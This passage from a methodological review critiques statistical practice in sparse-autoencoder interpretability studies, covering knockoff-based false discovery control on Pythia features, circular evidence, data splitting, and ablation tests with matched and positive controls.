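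The researcher then trains one classifier to predict the label from the features and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero. Each feature's score is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

W = |β| − |β̃|

For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, the two coefficients are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which:

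(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With the FDR limit q set to 0.1, a threshold that selects 50 features is acceptable if at most four other features score at least as far below zero as the threshold is above it, since (1 + 4) / 50 = 0.1. Because of the added 1, the method selects either no features or at least ten at this limit, so it isn't suited to finding a single one.

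Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. To estimate the covariances reliably, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This step doesn't use the sentiment labels, so it isn't circular, but it leaves out 98 percent of the dictionary, including most rare features. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed.

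The FDR guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. SAE features are mostly zero and never negative, whereas the knockoffs follow a normal distribution and are almost never exactly zero. The abstract mentions this approximation, but the paper also claims that the guarantee doesn't require normality, which isn't true of the method as applied. The error may be small, since this kind of regression depends largely on correlations, which the knockoffs match. Enkhbayar could check this by creating artificial labels from a few known features and counting how many other features the method selects.

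Some of the paper's other evidence is circular. The method selected features for their high scores, yet the paper reports an effect size of 1.79 between the scores of selected and rejected features as a sign that the method separates signal from noise. If all 512 scores were random draws from a bell curve, the same comparison between the top quarter and the rest would give an effect size of about 2.7. The paper also measures the classifier's accuracy of 77.4 percent on the sentences used to train it.

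Enkhbayar concludes that about 75 percent of the features are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow either, because a rejected feature may duplicate another one, have an effect too small to detect, or represent something unrelated to sentiment, such as dates. The method also seems to have missed some informative features, since 332 of the 512 scores are positive and at most 180 are negative. If useless features are equally likely to score positive or negative, at least 150 or so features should be informative.

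The paper describes features with very negative scores as actively misleading, but such scores are expected by chance, and the method uses them to estimate the error rate. The knockoffs are also generated randomly, and Enkhbayar used only one seed. Repeating the procedure with other seeds would show which of the 129 features it selects consistently. Even those features would only be associated with sentiment, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't make them causes of the model's output.

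### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose features on one part of the data and test them on another. This needs no assumptions about how the features are distributed, and the second test can be of a different kind, such as an ablation. The main drawback is that each part is smaller, so researchers may miss weak features.

The test data also has to be independent of the selection. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) chose the 30 features most enriched in proteins from a particular part of the cell, then trained a protein model to generate sequences that activate them. The new sequences activated 90 percent of the target features on average, but because training rewarded activating those features, this result can't show whether their labels are right.

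A second neural network, ProtGPS, gave better evidence by predicting where the new proteins would go in the cell. For the nuclear pore, the new proteins scored 0.84 on average, compared with 0.42 for natural proteins with that label. But ProtGPS comes from the same earlier study as the labels that Liu and colleagues used to choose the features. If it was trained on those labels, it could repeat their errors. Measuring where the proteins go in living cells would be a more independent test.

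### Enrichment against ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, an October 2026 preprint, examines how often a feature that is strongly associated with a word also helps the model predict that word. It combines separate data with a separate kind of test. The researchers trained SAEs at two layers of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

They divided 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text into three blocks. They trained the SAEs on 60 percent of the sequences, used the next 20 percent to choose each feature's label, and tested the labels on the last 20 percent. The blocks contain different articles, which makes the test stricter than splitting sequences at random. However, the SAEs had little training data. Pythia accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the 720 training sequences contain at most about 1.5 million tokens, compared with 100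 million in the study by Heap and colleagues.

A feature's label is the next token that is most enriched when the feature fires. If a token makes up 0.1 percent of the text but follows 5 percent of the positions where the feature fires, its enrichment is 50. The researchers required an enrichment above 4, which left between 605 and 1,453 features at each layer. They then took the 150 most enriched features at each of the four layers, 600 in total.

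They also ran four nulls at each layer: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, a real direction with added noise, and a feature that almost never fires. All 16 were rejected, with enrichments of at most 1.2. But the real features they altered had enrichments of 137 to 187, and even the noisy copies lost almost all of that enrichment. The researchers admit that "this suite tests little".

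The way they measured the nulls partly explains this. Enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the share of positions where a candidate fires. They counted the first three kinds of null as firing wherever the activations had a positive component along the direction, which for a random direction may be around half of all positions. A null that fires half the time can't have an enrichment above 2, whatever it responds to. Raising the firing threshold so that each null fires as rarely as a real feature would make the test harder.

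### The ablation test and its controls

For each selected feature, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the model's activations and measured the increase in prediction error (loss). They compared the increase where the next token was the feature's label, ΔL(label), with the increase everywhere else, ΔL(other):

S = (ΔL(label) − ΔL(other)) / standard error of the difference

They counted the label as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL(label) was positive. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.30 before the labelled token and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.8 and the label passes.

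The researchers also matched each selected feature with three controls from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. They tested each control on the selected feature's label.

The researchers could test only 405 of the 600 features. Four had no suitable control, and the labels of 191 were too rare in the test block. Of those 191, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article in the labelling block and never in the test block. If the researchers had tested on the same text that supplied the labels, these features could have counted as 118 separate findings.

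| Model and layer | Features tested | Labels supported | Controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 (invalid) |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 (invalid) |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | |

The same labels pass far more often for selected features than for matched controls, with a confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.58 for the difference. Counting features with rare labels as failures would lower the share of labels supported from 0.45 to 0.31. The share is only slightly higher for the most enriched features, at 0.55 for the top 10 compared with 0.45 for all 150.

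The rate of 0.005 slightly understates how often controls pass, because a control result counts only if most of the three controls pass, while a selected feature has to pass just once. With one control per feature, the rate is 0.02. A feature with no effect should pass at a rate of about 0.025 by chance, so the controls behave as if they had no specific effect on the labelled token.

This may be because the controls seldom fire before that token. A stricter control would fire before that token as often as the selected feature does, but also before many other tokens. If such controls also passed often, the result would show only that removing an active feature harms the prediction.

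The positive controls check whether the ablation test can detect an effect that should be there. For each label, the researchers calculated the direction that most increases the model's score for that token, then ablated it. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions. In the larger one, ablation harmed other predictions more than the intended one 93 percent of the time at layer 8 and 19 percent of the time at layer 16, so the researchers treated those controls as invalid.

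At layer 8 of the larger model, the test detected only 7 percent of the positive controls but supported 42 percent of the features' labels, so the positive controls must be at least partly at fault. Even the sensitivity estimate of 0.90 may be too high, because the researchers calculated the directions on the same block of text they used for the test. A direction chosen for its strong effect may also be easier to detect than a typical feature.

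If the 0.90 applies to features, missed effects explain only a small part of the failures. In the smaller model, 0.40 of the labels passed, so the true share would be about 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44.

The researchers wrote down their main measure and selection rule before the first run with matched controls. In that run, 0.46 of labels were supported, against 0.07 for controls. After seeing this result, the researchers introduced the three-way split, redefined the labels and changed the ablation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* discloses these changes, and the main finding stayed nearly the same. Because several things changed at once, comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Running the final procedure on text not used in either run would rule out the possibility that the changes happened to suit this dataset.

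### What a failed ablation means

If a feature fails the test, the researchers didn't detect a specific contribution from it to predicting the labelled token, at that layer and on that text. The feature may still affect the model.

The label may be wrong, because it is the most enriched of many tokens and some labels will reflect a few articles in the labelling block. If the feature rarely fires before that token in new articles, removing the feature there will change very little. Recomputing the enrichment on the test block would show whether the label fails on new text or the feature fires in the right places but has no specific effect. The test may also have missed a small effect, especially for labels that occur only slightly more than the required 30 times.

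Another possibility is that other features act as backups, as alternative circuits can. To look for effects that ablation misses, the researchers added each feature at positions where it was inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the labelled token. This test supported 65% of the 405 labels, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. 70% of the labels passed at least one of the two tests.

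The activation test's result of 0.65 suggests that many of the failed features can influence the labelled token. But the test had no matched controls, so this result can't be compared with a chance rate, and the test wasn't part of the original plan. It also shows only that later layers respond when a feature is added, whereas ablation tests whether the model depends on the feature in ordinary text.

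Removing several related features together would test for backups more directly. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three of their features together in Qwen, the model filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless placeholder codes. When they suppressed one of the three hard enough to distort the activations by a similar amount, this happened in 1 of 90 answers. It never happened in 360 answers when they suppressed any of five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the distortion. The numbers are small, and the confidence intervals for the joint and single conditions overlap slightly, but the result fits the idea that features can partly replace one another.
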